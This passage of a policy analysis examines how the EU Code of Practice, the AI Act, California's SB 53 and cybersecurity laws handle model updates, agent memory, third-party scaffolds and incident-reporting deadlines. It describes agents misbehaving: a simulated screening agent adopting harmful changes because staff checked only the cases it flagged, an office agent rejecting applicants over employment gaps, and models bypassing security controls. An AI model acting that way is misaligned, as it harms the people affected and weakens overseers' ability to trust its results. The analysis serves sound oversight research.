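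That judgement can go wrong when many small gains add up. If each of 20 updates raises a model's success rate on a hacking test by one percentage point, a developer that compares each version only with the last will see 20 negligible changes, although the total gain is 20 points. The Code limits this problem by requiring an updated Model Report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models. A ChatGPT model that changed every 23 days would go through about eight versions in that time.

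A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The last exception requires the model's benchmark scores to be similar to or lower than the reference model's, although the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, which makes it harder to use last week's version as the reference.

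The AI Office may also receive the full evaluation results several weeks after users get the new model. A signatory normally has five business days to share an updated report, but it can take up to 15 more if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version without delay.

### Lighter tests and a safety margin

Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that the signatory chooses and justifies in its safety framework. These can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, or an increase in the number of users or the computing budget. A developer that ran the same hacking test every two weeks would produce the series of results that OpenAI's release notes and Cursor's posts lack. A time-based trigger works even if nobody has noticed a change. But if the developer runs the test with an empty memory and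 its own scaffold, the test will still miss what customers have added.

Measure 4.1 tries to allow for changes that nobody has seen yet. The signatory divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that underestimate the model, and for safeguards that fail. In simplified form:

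highest acceptable test result = danger threshold / largest gain expected before the next assessment

Suppose a signatory decides that a system able to complete ten-hour hacking tasks would be too dangerous. In AISI's experiment, the best models could complete tasks about seven times longer when given a larger token budget. If the signatory had tested only with the small budget, the highest acceptable result would be 10 / 7, or about 1.4 hours. A model that completed two-hour tasks in that test would fail, even though two hours is only a fifth of the ten-hour threshold.

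The Code requires signatories to test with budgets and scaffolds at least as good as those a likely attacker could use, which leaves less for the margin to cover. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and a suitable size is hard to choose because new scaffolds have done anything from barely raising scores to tripling them. Still, of these safeguards, only a margin could cover a stranger's scaffold or a customer's stored notes without the developer knowing about them.

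### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, the reassessment requirement has little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies in December 2027.

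The concept of substantial modification comes from older product law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares it with the EU's machinery rules, which define a substantial modification as an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The paper also cites Recital 128 of the AI Act, which exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and assessed at the start. A provider that expects to retrain its model every month could use its first assessment to describe the retraining and the tests that each new version must pass. It would then not need a new assessment each month.

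Memory fits this scheme badly. The provider of the office agent could plan for the agent to store preferences, but it could not plan for this particular preference. Nannini and colleagues examine the problem through the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, which treats a software change as a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- it alters the product's functions or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate
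- it changes the hazard or increases the risk
- someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service

The recruiter's note arguably meets the first two conditions, since the agent began applying a discriminatory criterion that nobody had assessed. It probably fails the third, because the customer's copy kept running. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch between single changes and continuous adaptation the deepest tension in the current framework. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If authorities agreed, the provider would have a much bigger problem than a missing reassessment, because it should not have sold the agent in that form.

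Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a way to keep such changes traceable in agents that screen a bank's customers. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent may change only its scaffold. Software tests each proposed change on past cases and records the result in a log that reveals tampering. It accepts a change only if there is a statistically significant drop in the type of error that prompted the change, and if the new version gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases the old one got right.

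Akhtyamov simulated 90 runs in which a new interpretation of the rules made the old screening too strict. The test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on cases held back for checking. In a comparison without the test, the agent adopted any change that reduced the errors staff could see. Staff reviewed every customer it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so flagging fewer people made the agent appear to improve. It adopted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

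In the simulation, a program rather than a language model picked changes from a prepared set that included the right one, so the results are evidence about the test but not about what a real agent would propose. In the hardest setting, the test blocked the right correction in half the runs. The test offers no protection when a supplier replaces the model underneath the scaffold. Akhtyamov links the design to the exemption for planned changes, but no supervisor has reviewed this argument, and a provider using the design would have planned only the test, not the changes.

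A similar test might have prevented the office agent's mistake if the software had also applied it to stored notes. If the rule against employment gaps had been tested on past applications that included some from parents, it would have rejected people whom the agent had rightly accepted.

### California's report on modified models

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one would publish a report. No authority has to approve the report, and the developer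 can release the model the same day.

The duty covers only models, so it does not apply to memory notes stored for a customer or to a scaffold from a company that has not trained a model.

### How the rules apply to three kinds of change

Third-party scaffolds fall outside most of these rules because their makers have few duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), companies that make tools for agents count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make these companies share information. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, however, can become its provider.

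A customer who retrains someone else's general-purpose model is less likely to take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Nannini and colleagues summarise, the threshold is retraining that uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's support conversations uses far less.

| Rule | New weights | Accumulated memory | Third-party scaffolds |
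|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Measure 7.6 (updated Model Report) | Full assessment before release if the developer's change is material | Within a "reasonable" time, once the developer is aware of a material change | The same as for memory |
| Code, Measure 1.2 (lighter tests) | Covered if a trigger point falls soon after the change | Missed if the test starts with an empty memory | Missed unless the developer tests with a similar scaffold |
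| Code, Measure 4.1 (safety margin) | Covers small gains between assessments | Covered if the margin is large enough | Covered if the margin is large enough |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification (in practice from December 2027) | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose and the provider did not plan it | Unclear, because nobody releases a modified product | May make the customer the provider; toolmakers have few duties |
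| SB 53, transparency report | Required if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Not covered | Not covered |

Measure 7.6 and SB 53 both let the developer decide whether a change is large enough to count. Developers will sometimes misjudge a change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so authorities still need to hear about incidents quickly.

### A warning within a day and the details later

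EU cybersecurity law already divides reports into stages. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare, an organisation must send an early warning to the national team that handles computer security incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report about a month after that.

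The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to notify the authorities fully of a severe incident. Nannini and colleagues argue that this law fits AI agents more naturally than the EU's other product rules, because it explicitly includes standalone software. A maker of office assistants could therefore have to report a flaw like EchoLeak within a day if attackers were using it. The law deals only with cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover discrimination by a screening agent.

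American states have chosen different limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the limit for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure is sometimes 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act adopted the 72-hour limit and, according to CSIS, added a 24-hour limit for an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Illinois copied California's 15-day and 24-hour limits. California's November report recommends a 48-hour limit, which would be shorter than the usual cybersecurity limit, but a single deadline for a complete report would still be harder to meet than one for an early warning.

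The Code already has several reporting stages, but its first report contains seven items and may come as late as day 15. An early warning could give just three facts: the exact version of the system, what happened, and who else might be in danger. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia such a warning about four weeks before its email. The developer could also confirm in the warning that it has saved a copy of the system and its logs, which matters most for an agent that rewrites its own memory.

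### Reporting near misses and new capabilities

An early warning still comes after an incident. Another proposal is for developers to report near misses or new capabilities as soon as they find them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU reporting duty depends on a causal link that can be hard to establish for an agent, because the harm may result from the model, the tools and the customer's settings together. A developer can report that its agent has become better at breaking into networks without proving that the agent caused any harm.

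The Code already contains a slow version of this. When a new capability or a near miss leads to an updated Model Report, the AI Office receives the report after the reassessment. If the developer did not make the change itself, testing could easily take 20 business days and the report another five, for a total of five weeks.

A duty to report every change would overwhelm the authorities, since OpenAI's Codex scaffold alone would generate about 645 reports a year. It would be better to require a report when a test shows that a model has reached a new risk tier under the Code, which already requires signatories to define these tiers in measurable terms. The signatory would notify the AI Office within days and send the full assessment later. These reports would be rare, but developers would have an incentive to test less often unless the rule also set how often they must test.

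Near misses are harder to define. An agent's failed password attempt might count as one, and automated tests of hacking ability constantly produce such attempts. A near-miss rule might have led OpenAI to report the irregular activity it detected before the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether anyone at the company would have recognised the activity as a near miss at the time.

### Live data for regulators

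Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to rely less on single reports and more on continuous information about how agents behave in use. A report that is accurate when the company writes it can be a poor description of the agent after it gains new tools. A data feed from the provider could show the change as it happened, and regulators would not have to wait for the company to decide that an incident was serious.

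However, someone would have to read the data. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread across six units with many other tasks. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 200 people to implement the Act, half of them in the safety unit. Base pay for senior technical staff is $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI. METR, which tests a much narrower range of risks, has about 30 staff.

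Continuous data would also expose far more personal information than an incident report does, since an office agent's activity is largely other people's letters and applications. A more limited version might send only counts, such as the number of blocked actions per day or the size of each customer's memory. Those counts could have revealed a sudden collapse in the size of an agent's notes, as in one of the memory experiments, but not one mistaken sentence about employment gaps.

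### Two proposals for California

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security.

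The wording would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases and Anthropic's breaches. The word "could" would also include some near misses. But monitoring speeds up reports only if the law also requires reporting what the monitoring finds, and the proposal does not address changes after release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI's definition of these incidents narrow. The definition would leave out, for example, a case where an agent harmed somebody without breaking into anything.

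Reports differ on how much of a reversal this was. Constantin says OpenAI once fought SB 53, and Engadget reports that the company opposed it in 2024. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* disputes this and describes a change of emphasis instead, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53.

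In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early but may see serious harm occur if they wait for evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies disclose their practices while public bodies check the claims.

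On this view, a reporting rule that brought in no information about the Hugging Face attack failed at its main purpose. The Carnegie report says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage incident information among the state's first design choices. Its advice may carry some weight, since one member of the writing group now works at Cal OES. Others who worked on the project have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates.

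### The case against shorter windows

A report written within a day will often contain little, because the developer may not know the cause or even which version was running. An authority that acts on a guess could order the wrong remedy. Late reports can also be inaccurate, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia was.

Shorter windows would also bring in more reports, because companies would have less time to rule out harmless incidents. Given its staffing, the AI Office could struggle to handle the extra reports. In California, the more visible problem so far has been too few reports.

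At a small company, the engineers who write an incident report are often the ones repairing the system, and they may have to file several reports. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a healthcare agent that exposes patient data. This could require a warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and a notification within 72 hours under data protection law, each in a different format and to a different authority. Financial firms have a further set of rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports, but it would need further legislation to work. Until then, a new deadline for AI incidents would add to the engineers' work.

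Staged reporting addresses part of this case. An early warning doesn't have to explain the cause, and one person can send it while others work on the repair. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to send one before they have the facts. But staged reporting does not help an overloaded authority, because each incident produces at least three documents. The authority would need to sort the warnings on arrival and respond immediately only to the urgent ones.

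In the office-agent example, a 24-hour warning would have reached the authority on day 1. It could have contained little more than the fact that one customer's agent had rejected applicants who took parental leave. The provider's software would not delete the log of the recruiter's remark until day 9. If the seven days that Article 73(8) allows ran from the warning, the authority would have had until day 8 to ask the provider to keep the log.
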